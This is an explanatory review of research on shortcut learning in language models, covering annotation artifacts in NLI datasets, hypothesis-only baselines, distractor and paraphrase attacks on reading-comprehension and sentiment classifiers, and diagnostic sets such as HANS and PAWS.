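# What distractor, paraphrase and diagnostic tests revealed about shortcut learning in language models

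## What a shortcut is and how a test can expose one

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine learning system learns a rule that works on data resembling its training data but fails elsewhere. It affects image classifiers and game-playing programs as well as language models. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers found that language models with high scores on standard tests often relied on surface cues, such as a negation word or words shared by two sentences. They exposed this reliance by hiding half of the input from a classifier, adding irrelevant sentences to a passage, rewording questions, or writing test items on which the suspected cue pointed to the wrong answer.

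### The two tasks behind most of the evidence

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, a dataset of 570,152 such pairs. Paid online workers saw the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the scene, one that might be true, and one definitely false. Their instructions included an example of each. For the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction. The workers' writing habits can leave patterns in the hypotheses that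 reveal the label. Researchers call these patterns annotation artifacts.

Reading comprehension is the other task. The best-known dataset for it in those years was *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), which has 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles. Every answer is a span, a stretch of text that the system must pick out of a given paragraph. One paragraph explains that precipitation falls under gravity. The question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the answer is "gravity". A reader finds the phrase and works out that "under" marks a cause here, not a place. A program could also find the sentence that mentions both precipitation and falling, and return a likely noun from it. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, pointed out that such a program can earn a good average score if its cues are usually right.

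### Sorting the rules a model might learn

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) connected these observations to similar ones in computer vision. Any trained classifier implements some decision rule, a mapping from inputs to answers, and the paper sorts the possible rules by which tests each one passes. In its example, a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always at the top left or bottom right.

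The widest set contains all possible decision rules, most of them useless. For example, "answer star whenever there is a white pixel" is useless because both kinds of picture have white pixels. A smaller set within this one contains the rules that fit the training pictures, though some of these amount to memorising the pictures and fail on new ones. A still smaller set contains the rules that also pass a same-distribution test, whose items come from the same source as the training data (also called i.i.d., for independent and identically distributed). At least three rules pass this test in the toy case: classifying by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by location.

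Only the rule based on shape is the intended solution. It still works on a shifted, or out-of-distribution (o.o.d.), test, whose items differ systematically from the training data, for instance because the objects have moved. A shortcut is a rule that passes the same-distribution test but fails the shifted one. The network had learned a rule based on location, and its accuracy fell to chance once the experimenters controlled for location.

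### Why a same-distribution test cannot tell them apart

In the star-and-moon data, the location rule and the shape rule give the same answer on every picture the source can produce. Both therefore score 100% on any test from that source, and a test of a million pictures can't distinguish them any better than a test of a hundred. More generally, the accuracies of two rules can differ by at most the share of test items on which their answers differ.

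Cues in language are rarely that perfect. In an invented example, an NLI test has 1,000 contradictions, 900 of which contain a negation word, and 1,000 entailments, 100 of which do. A program that labels every item with a negation word a contradiction and every other item an entailment gets 900 of each right, for an accuracy of 90%. Its accuracy is (*p* + 1 − *q*)/2, where *p* is the share of contradictions with a negation word and *q* is the share of entailments with one. If someone rebuilds the test so that negation is equally common under both labels, *p* equals *q* and the program's accuracy falls to 50%, however common negation is.

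Compare a second imaginary program, which does work out what the sentences mean but makes random mistakes on one item in ten.

| Test items (invented) | Negation rule | Error-prone reader |
|---|---|---|
| Original mix | 90% | 90% |
| Negation equally common in both labels | 50% | 90% |
| Only items where the cue misleads | 0% | 90% |

The original test did contain 200 items on which the cue misleads, and splitting the results by negation would have shown the difference that the average hides. A same-distribution test is therefore strictly unable to expose a shortcut only when the cue is perfect, as in the toy pictures. When the cue is imperfect, the test holds some evidence, but finding it requires suspecting the right cue first. Intermediate results also need careful interpretation. A program that followed the cue on a random half of the items and read the rest correctly would drop from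 95% to 75%, but that drop measures its reliance on negation only if rebuilding the test did not make the items harder in some other way.

Something very similar happens with real models. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) started with BERT, a language model that Google had already trained on general text, and trained it further on NLI examples (fine-tuning) one hundred separate times. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the final classifying layer and the order of the training examples. On a same-distribution test, all hundred scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers also tested them on pairs in which the hypothesis swaps the premise's subject and object. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not entail "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give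 50%. Nobody could have predicted a run's accuracy on these pairs from its standard score. A claim about how "BERT" handles some construction may therefore apply to only one training run.

### Where shortcuts come from

Geirhos and colleagues attribute shortcuts to the combined effect of the training data and the training objective. Cows mostly stand on grass, so grass predicts "cow", and a larger collection of photographs from the same sources will mostly show cows on grass too. A classifier learns to separate the labels and can use any feature sufficient for that, because training does not penalise it for ignoring a cow's other features. The usual training objective even encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. In their language example, a BERT model judged arguments better than chance by detecting the word "not".

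They conclude that networks always learn the easiest solution available, and that which solution is easiest depends on the combination of architecture, data, objective and optimisation procedure. A convolutional network, for example, could not have taken the location shortcut, because it processes every part of an image in the same way. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguished a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it. They varied both properties in artificial data with two features, and found that a network can learn a shortcut even when the training data contain a more reliable feature. Networks with nonlinear layers could come to prefer a feature that was right 85% of the time over one that was right 90% of the time, provided the less reliable feature's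 signal was much larger. Linear models showed little of this bias, and deeper networks showed more.

Theorists have not yet settled when this must happen. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that, in a two-layer network, a simple cue inevitably dominates a more complex intended rule when the cue's correlation with the label is at its maximum. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), Li, Gai and Zhang find that training on small random batches favours the intended feature, while training on all the data at once favours the shortcut. The two results rest on different idealised assumptions, and neither is about a language model.

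### Reading a high score, and building a better test

Psychologists met this problem long before computer scientists did. Geirhos and colleagues retell the story of laboratory rats that seemed to distinguish colours remarkably well in a maze but were actually smelling the paint. Lloyd Morgan's 1903 rule for such cases is not to explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one explains it fairly. The version for machine learning is that nobody should credit a model with a high-level ability when shortcut learning adequately explains the result. Someone who invokes this rule ought to show that a shortcut could produce the score, for example by running a deliberately crude baseline. The rule is about where the burden of proof lies, and its proposers explicitly deny that it means networks lack high-level abilities.

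They also set three conditions for a good shifted test. Its data must differ clearly from the training data. It must have a well-defined correct solution, which rules out testing a photograph classifier on white noise. And most current models must struggle with it. This last condition concerns what is worth a researcher's time and has no bearing on whether a test is valid. If people keep the tests that models fail and discard the ones they pass, the surviving collection will also make models look worse than a fair sample would.

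In an adversarial attack, a tester searches for a change to the input that makes a particular model go wrong. Geirhos and colleagues regard this as another shifted test, one that uses the worst-case data for that model. If the answer flips even though the change preserves the meaning, the model is probably relying on something like a shortcut. Worst cases show that failures exist close to ordinary inputs, but they are weak evidence of how often ordinary users would meet one. Jia and Liang also require that a human still judge the stated answer correct after the change, because otherwise the tester may have made the mistake.

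### Who decides what the intended rule is?

All of this assumes that someone knows which rule is the right one. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the choice is "in the eye of the beholder", although they add that people often have clear expectations. They also note that in medicine one may want a system that does not decide as humans do. Bell and Wang (2024) go further in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*. Of the 287 papers they examined, 44% objected to correlations that fail to generalise, 36% to irrelevant ones, 28% to harmful ones and 18% to ones that a human would not use, with some papers raising several of these objections. Only 12 papers relied on a causal definition. Bell and Wang also observe that no rule generalises to every possible distribution, because one can construct data in which any given correlation fails. A claim that a model "fails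 under shift" is therefore incomplete without saying which shift is meant and why it matters.

The objection is a good one, but it is weaker for NLI than for photographs. The definition of entailment fixes most of the answers, and anyone who accepts it must reject the rule "negation means contradiction", whatever they think about human-likeness. Some answers still depend on convention, though. Bowman and colleagues discuss a pair of sentences, one about a boat sinking in the Pacific Ocean and the other about a boat sinking in the Atlantic. The pair is a contradiction if both sentences describe the same event, and neutral otherwise. A model that fails on pairs like this may only have learned a different convention.

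### Two opposite kinds of error

A model is overstable when it keeps the same answer even though the meaning has changed. Jia and Liang give the example of a model that treats "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" as interchangeable. A model is oversensitive when it changes its answer even though the meaning is the same. *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models* (Niu and Bansal, 2018) tested for this with rewordings such as "She bought a bike" and "She purchased a bicycle", to which a dialogue system should respond in the same way.

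A single rule can cause both overstability, which is too little attention to wording, and oversensitivity, which is too much. Suppose an NLI program answers "entailment" exactly when every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. Given the premise "The doctor visited the lawyer yesterday", it correctly answers "entailment" for the hypothesis "The doctor visited the lawyer". It is overstable because it gives the same answer for "The lawyer visited the doctor", which the premise doesn't entail. It is also oversensitive because it changes its answer for "The physician visited the lawyer", where only a synonym has been substituted. Both errors occur because the program checks for shared words rather than meaning. A model that passes a paraphrase test may therefore still be overstable, and training it to disregard differences in wording could make overstability worse.

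### Three claims that need separate evidence

Discussions of shortcuts often conflate three claims. The easiest to establish is that the data contain a cue. In the invented negation example, counting the words is enough to show this, without testing the model under study.

If a crude classifier scores well using the cue alone, other models could do the same, but a larger model trained on the same data may have learned something better. To show that a particular model uses the cue, researchers have to change the cue, keep everything else as constant as they can, and check whether the model's answers change with it.

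The hardest claim to support is that a model lacks the ability being tested, and a failed test is not enough to establish it. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, distinguish performance (how well behaviour meets some standard on a task) from competence (the capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions). They argue that researchers readily doubt a language model's successes but seldom its failures. In one of their cases, a small network trained on modular (clock-style) addition had already formed a general method for the task, but leftover memorised answers still interfered with its test results. In another, language models had done worse than people on deeply nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions and practice. When the prompt included a few worked examples, the models did as well as the people or better.

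## What the hypothesis alone gives away

Whether a hypothesis follows from a premise depends on both sentences. A classifier that receives only the hypothesis should therefore be no more accurate than always guessing the most common label. In 2018, several research groups independently trained such a classifier, called a hypothesis-only baseline (a kind of partial-input baseline), on SNLI and found that it was about twice as accurate as always guessing the most common label.

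### How the writing task left cues

SNLI's workers had to write three sentences for every caption. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, suggest that they used a few strategies to do this quickly. For the caption "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock", the worker wrote the true sentence by making the details vaguer ("There are at least three people on a loading dock"), the possible one by adding a motive ("A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family"), and the false one by using a negation ("A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks"). Each sentence is fine on its own, and the cue appears only across the whole dataset, where generic words go with entailment, purposes with neutral and negation with contradiction.

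The instructions probably encouraged some of this. Their example described two dogs running through a field. The entailed sentence called them "animals outdoors", and the neutral sentence added a purpose, "to catch a stick". "Animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most typical of SNLI entailments.

A second dataset, MultiNLI, came from much the same procedure. In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) took premises from ten genres, including fiction, travel guides and telephone calls, to get more varied language than photo captions offer. Their 387 workers produced 433,000 pairs. The training data covers only five of the genres. The "matched" test uses those five, and the "mismatched" test uses the other five.

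Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and two-word sequences, on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test correctly, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. On MultiNLI it scored 53.9% on the matched test and 52.3% on the mismatched one, compared with about 35% for the same baseline. New subject matter hardly weakened the cues, presumably because the same pool of workers wrote the hypotheses for every genre. Testing on new genres therefore does little to reveal whether a model relies on these cues.

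### Which words, and how much they explain

To find the cues, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

The ratio compares how often the word and the label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. With three equally common labels, a word spread evenly over them has a ratio of 1 and a PMI of zero. A word found only in contradictions has a ratio of 3, the maximum. Any word that occurs only once in the dataset also reaches 3, so the researchers added 100 to every count. A word seen once then has a ratio of about 1.01, while a word seen 3,000 times, 2,400 of them in contradictions, still has a ratio of about 2.3.

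The words most typical of each label fit the strategies. For entailments they include "instrument" and "outside", and for neutral hypotheses "tall", "sad", "favorite" and "because". For contradictions they include "nobody" and "no", but also "sleeping", which rules out almost any activity, and "cat", because so many of the photographs show dogs. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that every hypothesis containing "nobody is" was a contradiction. A cue this reliable can still be rare. None of the five words most typical of SNLI contradictions occurs in more than 3.2% of them, so negation words can account for only a small part of the 67%, and the rest must come from many weaker cues combined.

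The length of a hypothesis is one clue to its label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine tokens (roughly, words), while 60% of entailments have seven or fewer. Workers seem to have written many entailments by deleting words from the premise, as 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from the premise, against 0.2% of the others. Only a model that sees both sentences can detect this overlap.

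### Easy and Hard examples

Gururangan and colleagues then divided each test set into Easy pairs, which fastText had labelled correctly without the premise, and Hard pairs, which it had not. They retrained three of the best NLI models of the time on full pairs. The strongest, DIIN, scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, 93.4% on the Easy pairs and 72.7% on the Hard ones. On matched MultiNLI, it scored 87.6% on the Easy pairs and 64.1% on the Hard ones. The researchers concluded that such models "rely heavily" on artifacts.

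The drop is real, but the split doesn't support so strong a conclusion. A model that only reproduced fastText's answers would score 100% on Easy pairs and 0% on Hard ones, so DIIN was also doing something else. Hard pairs may also be difficult for other reasons. For instance, people disagree about some labels, and pairs with doubtful labels are more likely to be Hard.

Deleting the Easy pairs from the training data can create new artifacts. In the invented test from the previous section, 900 of 1,000 contradictions and 100 of 1,000 entailments contain a negation word. Removing every pair that the negation rule classifies correctly leaves 100 contradictions without negation and 100 entailments with it, so negation now predicts entailment perfectly. Gururangan and colleagues add that models learn true things from Easy pairs, such as that a dog is an animal. They suggest balancing a cue across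 the labels instead of removing the examples that contain it.

### Ten datasets

In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same kind of test with a neural network on ten datasets. In the *elicited* datasets, a person wrote the hypothesis for a given label. In the *judged* ones, software paired the sentences and people chose the label. The *recast* ones were converted automatically from datasets made for other tasks.

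| Dataset | Construction | Hypothesis only | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Elicited | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI (matched, development set) | Elicited | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SciTail | Judged | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| JOCI | Judged | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| ADD-1 | Judged | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| SICK | Judged | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| MPE | Judged | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| SPR | Recast | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| FN+ | Recast | 61.1% | 57.5% |
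| DPR | Recast | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The baseline beat the most common label on six of the ten. To look for give-away words, Poliak and colleagues used a simpler measure than PMI, the share of a word's occurrences that carry a given label:

p(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word)

"Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference" ranks the words that best predict a label by frequency, because a rare word helps a classifier little even if it is reliable. In SNLI, three of the top ten contradiction words concern sleep. In MPE, where the hypothesis-only baseline did no better than always guessing the most common label, even the most skewed words were spread much more evenly across the labels.

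Give-away words do not explain every success. On FN+, the classifier had apparently learned to detect bad grammar. The dataset was made by software that replaced one word of a sentence with a supposed paraphrase, which sometimes produced sentences like "That is the way the system creations". In samples of 50, 88% of the hypotheses the classifier correctly labelled as entailed were grammatical, but only 20% of those it correctly labelled as not entailed were.

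The most striking result is on SPR, where the hypothesis-only baseline scored 86.6% and the best published system, which used both sentences, scored 80.6%. SPR's hypotheses concern properties of the participants in an event, such as whether they were aware of it. The classifier correctly accepted "Experts were sentient" and rejected "The campaign was sentient", which anyone could do without a premise. A successful baseline therefore shows that the hypothesis predicts the label, but the reason may be ordinary world knowledge rather than a quirk of the dataset. Poliak and colleagues regard using such knowledge as legitimate language understanding, though outside the spirit of a task meant to depend on two sentences.

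The four datasets on which the baseline found no cue are also the four smallest, with between 3,400 and 10,000 pairs each. They may contain cues that the classifier had too little data to learn.

### Why a failed baseline does not clear a dataset

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed that a dataset can pass a hypothesis-only test and still be trivial to solve. They made three copies of every SNLI pair, gave each a different label, and replaced the premise with the name of that label. Each hypothesis then appeared equally often with all three labels, so a hypothesis-only classifier could only guess, but a model that also saw the premise could read the answer there.

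A premise-only classifier would catch that trick, so they built another dataset that defeats both. They put one code word in the premise and one in the hypothesis, and the combination fixed the label:

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in premise | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C in premise | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E in premise | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

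Each row and each column contains every label once. Neither code word alone carries any information, yet together they determine the answer.

Real data contain milder versions. Feng and colleagues trained a BERT-based classifier on SNLI hypotheses alone, and it reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 88.3% when it was given the full premise as well. Adding only the last noun of the premise raised accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6%, which means the classifier solved 15% of the pairs it had missed with the hypothesis alone. In one of these pairs, the noun is "camera" and the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying". A person would see no contradiction between the two, but the classifier correctly answered "contradiction", apparently because children near cameras in the training captions are usually smiling.

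Dataset builders still draw the inference that Feng and colleagues warned against. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports hypothesis-only F1 scores (F1 combines precision and recall) of 21% to 29%, below the 33.3% expected from guessing, and concludes that the data are robust against simple artifacts. These scores are some evidence about the hypotheses, but none about patterns that span both sentences. A score below chance also doesn't mean that a dataset is especially clean, because a program that always answered "neutral" would have an F1 of about 17%, averaged over three equally common labels.

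### Whether models with both sentences use the cue

A successful hypothesis-only baseline shows that the cue exists, but a model given both sentences may not use it. To test this, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, on full SNLI pairs. They picked test pairs that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting classifier had labelled correctly, and rewrote each premise by hand to change the correct label, leaving the hypothesis as it was. For example, "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicted a premise about a girl walking an ox in a green field. The new premise put her on the ox in the middle of the Sahara, which made the hypothesis an entailment.

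A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would keep its old answer and be wrong. RoBERTa was right on about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI pairs on average, compared with 91% on the ordinary test, and on about 75% of 300 items from a related two-label task. So the model did use the premise. But its accuracy was only 42% when the edit turned a neutral pair into an entailment, compared with 76% to 90% for every other change of label. This is consistent with the embellishments typical of neutral hypotheses still leading the model to answer "neutral", although the experiment did not isolate that cause.

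Editing by hand limits a study to a few hundred items. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated the editing. They took pairs that a model had labelled as something other than neutral, replaced the premise with one drawn at random from another pair, and counted how often the model changed its answer. Since two random sentences are usually unrelated, a model that uses the premise should nearly always change its answer. They tested ten datasets across four tasks this way.

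The results depended heavily on the data. Fine-tuned models changed their answers 97% to 100% of the time on RTE, an older and smaller NLI dataset, but only 47% to 82% of the time on MultiNLI. Models did not always rely on strong cues. On three reading-comprehension datasets, partial-input models beat the most common answer by 32 to 71 points, yet models given the full input changed their answers more than 95% of the time. On MultiNLI, GPT-3 changed its answers 92.9% of the time with no examples in its prompt and 62.0% of the time with three sets of examples, even as its ordinary accuracy improved.

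This test would miss a model that merely counts shared words, because a random premise shares few words with the hypothesis. Detecting that model takes a diagnostic set such as HANS. Elazar and colleagues also had to leave out SNLI. Only 70% of the random SNLI pairs they checked were neutral, because so many of the captions describe a man or a woman doing something. MultiNLI's training data contains nothing like these unrelated pairs, so models may have scored poorly partly because the pairs were unfamiliar. When the researchers added such pairs to the training of one model, T5-large, its score on the test rose from 71.5% to 99.7% while its accuracy stayed at 89.3%. It may have stopped relying on the hypothesis alone, or it may have learned only to recognise unrelated sentences.

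### Cues in newer datasets

Replacing the crowd workers with language models made the artifacts worse. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the original SNLI instructions and a third of its training captions. Hypothesis-only BERT classifiers scored between 86% and 96% on the models' data, against 72% on the human-written data. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions, over a fifth of all it wrote. Mistral overused "sitting" and "couch", which both appear in the instructions' example. In an extended version of the study, *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), a simple classifier using only ten words exceeded 60% on each model's data, but on SNLI it barely beat always guessing the most common label.

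Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each source and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's. GPT-4's data had much stronger cues even though its labels were slightly better. Checking examples one at a time cannot reveal these cues, because they appear only as patterns across many examples.

The same method works well outside NLI. Some recent benchmarks test whether a model can read the log of an AI agent's failed run and identify the step that caused the failure. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined one of these benchmarks, Who&When Pro, whose builders had inserted an error into each run. A simple classifier that scored each step separately, without comparing it with any other, found the faulty step in all 311 runs of one agent and in 95% of another's. GPT-4.1, given the whole log, scored 58.8% on the first agent. In 310 of that agent's 311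 runs, its written reasoning stopped at the inserted error, so even the cruder rule of picking the last step with reasoning was almost always right.

Xu and Gao then tested whether judges used that cue by adding plausible reasoning after the error. Models fine-tuned on the benchmark, which had scored at least 99.7%, lost between 31 and 99 points, while judges without that training lost at most 9. The cue therefore mattered much more to the fine-tuned models. The classifier's success is harder to interpret, because the mistake may be plain enough for a careful reader to notice in the faulty step itself.

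Sometimes the cue comes from how people defined the label. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied customer-service agents that mostly failed by giving up. On three sets of these runs, always naming the last step as the decisive one was right 67% to 96% of the time. But when they replayed 596 failures, only 11% contained a step that had made success impossible. In the rest, the step labeled decisive was by convention the point where the agent gave up, usually the last step. On failures with a verified decisive step, the last-step rule fell to near chance. They recommend reporting how far a method exceeds the best rule that ignores the content of the run. On other benchmarks, several published systems still beat that kind of rule by a wide margin.

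## What distractors, paraphrases and diagnostic sets showed about models

Hiding half of the input mainly reveals cues in a dataset. To test how a model behaves when given the full input, researchers alter the text and observe how its answers change.

### Sentences that resemble an answer

Jia and Liang's main attack, AddSent, adds one sentence to the end of a SQuAD paragraph. For a question such as "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", the added sentence resembles the question but does not answer it.

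1. A program alters the question so that it asks about something else. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. The result is "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one, using a fixed list of 26 types. Here it picks "Central Park".
3. About 50 hand-written rules combine the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
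4. Five online workers each correct the grammar, and three others discard any version that is still ungrammatical or that conflicts with the right answer. AddSent then tries the surviving versions on the model and keeps whichever one produces the worst answer.

Jia and Liang tested the attack on sixteen published models, using 1,000 questions. The average F1 score, which here measures word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 75.4 to 36.4. All sixteen models predate BERT, and Samuel Bowman, SNLI's lead author, later objected to people citing failures this old as evidence against newer systems.

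People also did worse under AddSent, dropping from 92.6 to 79.5. This is mostly because AddSent keeps the worst of up to five attempts, and people who answer five times will occasionally make a mistake. AddOneSent, which adds one randomly chosen approved sentence without querying the model, is a fairer comparison. On AddOneSent, people lost 3.4 points, while the sixteen models lost about 29 on average.

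The source of the wrong answers is more informative than the size of the drop. Jia and Liang looked at questions that their four main models had answered correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. The model took its answer from the added sentence in 96.6% of these failures, whereas only 27.3% of people's errors after the attack came from that sentence. The added sentence repeated most of the question's words and had a plausible noun where the answer should be, so a program that matches words would make the same mistake. If the extra text had only confused the models, their mistakes would have been spread over the whole paragraph.

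Other patterns fit the same explanation. A model that relies on word matching should be more likely to answer correctly despite the distractor when the original paragraph matches the question especially well. The strongest of the four models was an ensemble (several trained copies combined) of a system called BiDAF. Of the questions it still got right, 41.5% shared a four-word sequence with the original paragraph, compared with 21.0% of those it got wrong. A word-matching model should also do better on short questions, because changing one word of a short question leaves few words for the distractor to share with it. Questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of this model's successes and 11.8% of its failures.

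Word matching doesn't fully explain the models' errors. In another attack, the researchers searched for any ten words that would mislead a model, whether or not they made sense. Average F1 across the four models fell from 75.7 to 6.7 when the search could include words from the question. It still fell to 46.1 when the search could use only common English words, a drop that shared vocabulary explains poorly.

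### Rewordings that change the answer

Distractors expose overstability, while paraphrase attacks look for oversensitivity by rewording the input and trying to keep its meaning.

In *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (2018), Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues trained a network to rewrite a sentence in a chosen grammatical pattern. They used it to attack a classifier that sorted sentences from film reviews into positive and negative. The classifier was right about "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" but wrong about "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure". The researchers tried ten grammatical patterns on each sentence. For 41.8% of the held-out sentences, the classifier was right about the original but wrong about at least one paraphrase.

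In *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP models*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) looked for simple replacement rules that cause errors on many inputs. Such a rule might shorten "What is" to "What's" in every question. In user studies, their generated rules caused four times as many mistakes as the bugs that human experts found. A rule is better evidence than a single changed answer because a tester can apply it to new inputs and check whether the same small edit keeps causing errors.

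A changed answer rarely identifies a particular shortcut. Word matching predicts which wrong answer a model will give when a distractor is added, but in a task with only two labels, every error produces the other label, whatever the cause. The model may have relied on word order, mishandled an unusual phrase, or given the two labels nearly equal probability from the start. Testing more paraphrases also makes at least one error more likely. A classifier that erred at random on 5% of paraphrases would get at least one of ten wrong about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

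The rewording may also have changed the meaning. One of the network's paraphrases dropped the words "moody, heartbreaking" from the start of a review. When online workers labelled 100 successful attacks, they chose the original label only 77.1% of the time. There were only two labels, so they agreed with the supposedly fooled classifier the other 22.9% of the time. By contrast, Jia and Liang checked 100 successful distractors and found only one that a reader could take as answering the question.

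### Test items written against a named shortcut

A diagnostic set gives stronger evidence because its builders state the suspected rule in advance and write items that the rule gets wrong. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a diagnostic set for NLI. HANS tests three rules, each a special case of the one before. The table gives an example of each rule's mistakes and the accuracy of a BERT model trained on MultiNLI.

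| Rule | What it assumes | Premise and hypothesis it gets wrong | BERT, entailed pairs | BERT, non-entailed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
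| Constituent | A premise entails any complete grammatical unit inside it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

Random guessing would score 50% in every cell of the last two columns, and a model that strictly followed the rules would score 100% in the first of these columns and 0% in the second. BERT's scores were close to those of the strict rule-follower, although it scored 84% on the ordinary MultiNLI test. People also made mistakes on HANS. Online workers averaged 76% and three linguists averaged 97%. But the workers did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed ones (77%), so the rules do not explain the workers' mistakes.

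MultiNLI has few training examples that would teach a model not to use the rules. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that support the lexical-overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could learn a second shortcut about negation to handle those pairs and still rely on the first.

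Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) replicated the result in *UNMASK* by training BERT-base on MultiNLI three more times. The models averaged 84.6% on the ordinary test and 9.5% on the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs. Scores on those pairs had a standard deviation of 9.8 points, which fits the wide variation between BERT runs described earlier.

HANS alone can't show that shared words cause these answers, because every hypothesis in it consists of words from its premise. A model that answered "entailment" to any short, odd sentence about doctors and actors would get the same scores. Ravuru and Srivastava tested the effect of shared words by having GPT-4o edit ordinary MultiNLI pairs to reduce the overlap while keeping the correct label. BERT's probability for "entailment" fell by an average of 15 points. This is an upper limit on the effect of the overlap, since an edit can also remove other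 cues.

The same procedure, applied to nine other cues, did not clearly show that BERT used all of them. The cue most strongly associated with its label was a word like "always" in the premise combined with a word like "never" in the hypothesis. Pairs with this cue were usually labelled as contradictions. Removing it had no reliable effect on BERT, but only 27 edited pairs were usable, too few to rule out a modest effect.

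*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) applies the same idea to another task, deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" contain the same words but describe different journeys. To make many such pairs, a program swapped words within real sentences and kept the fluent results, and five people judged each pair. Word matching rarely fails on a standard training set for the task, questions from the website Quora, because only about 1,000 of its pairs have identical words and 80% of those are paraphrases.

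BERT trained on the Quora questions scored 90.5% on the ordinary test and 33.5% on PAWS pairs made from the same kind of question. Every other model tested also scored below 40%. About 31% of these PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so a program that answered "paraphrase" every time would have done almost as well as BERT.

Performance collapsed most completely on a task that Habernal and colleagues introduced in *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017). Each item gives a reason and a claim, and the system must choose which of two warrants, or unstated assumptions, connects them. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) found that BERT scored 77%, three points below the average for untrained people, but that cue words accounted for the entire result.

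Niven and Kao balanced the cues by adding a copy of each item with the claim negated and the correct answer switched. The switch works because the rejected warrant, taken with the same reason, supports the opposite claim. In the balanced set, every warrant was right once and wrong once, so its words alone could not indicate the answer. All the models they tested on it scored at chance. This drop is harder to attribute to difficulty than the gap between Easy and Hard pairs, because balancing reuses the same warrants.

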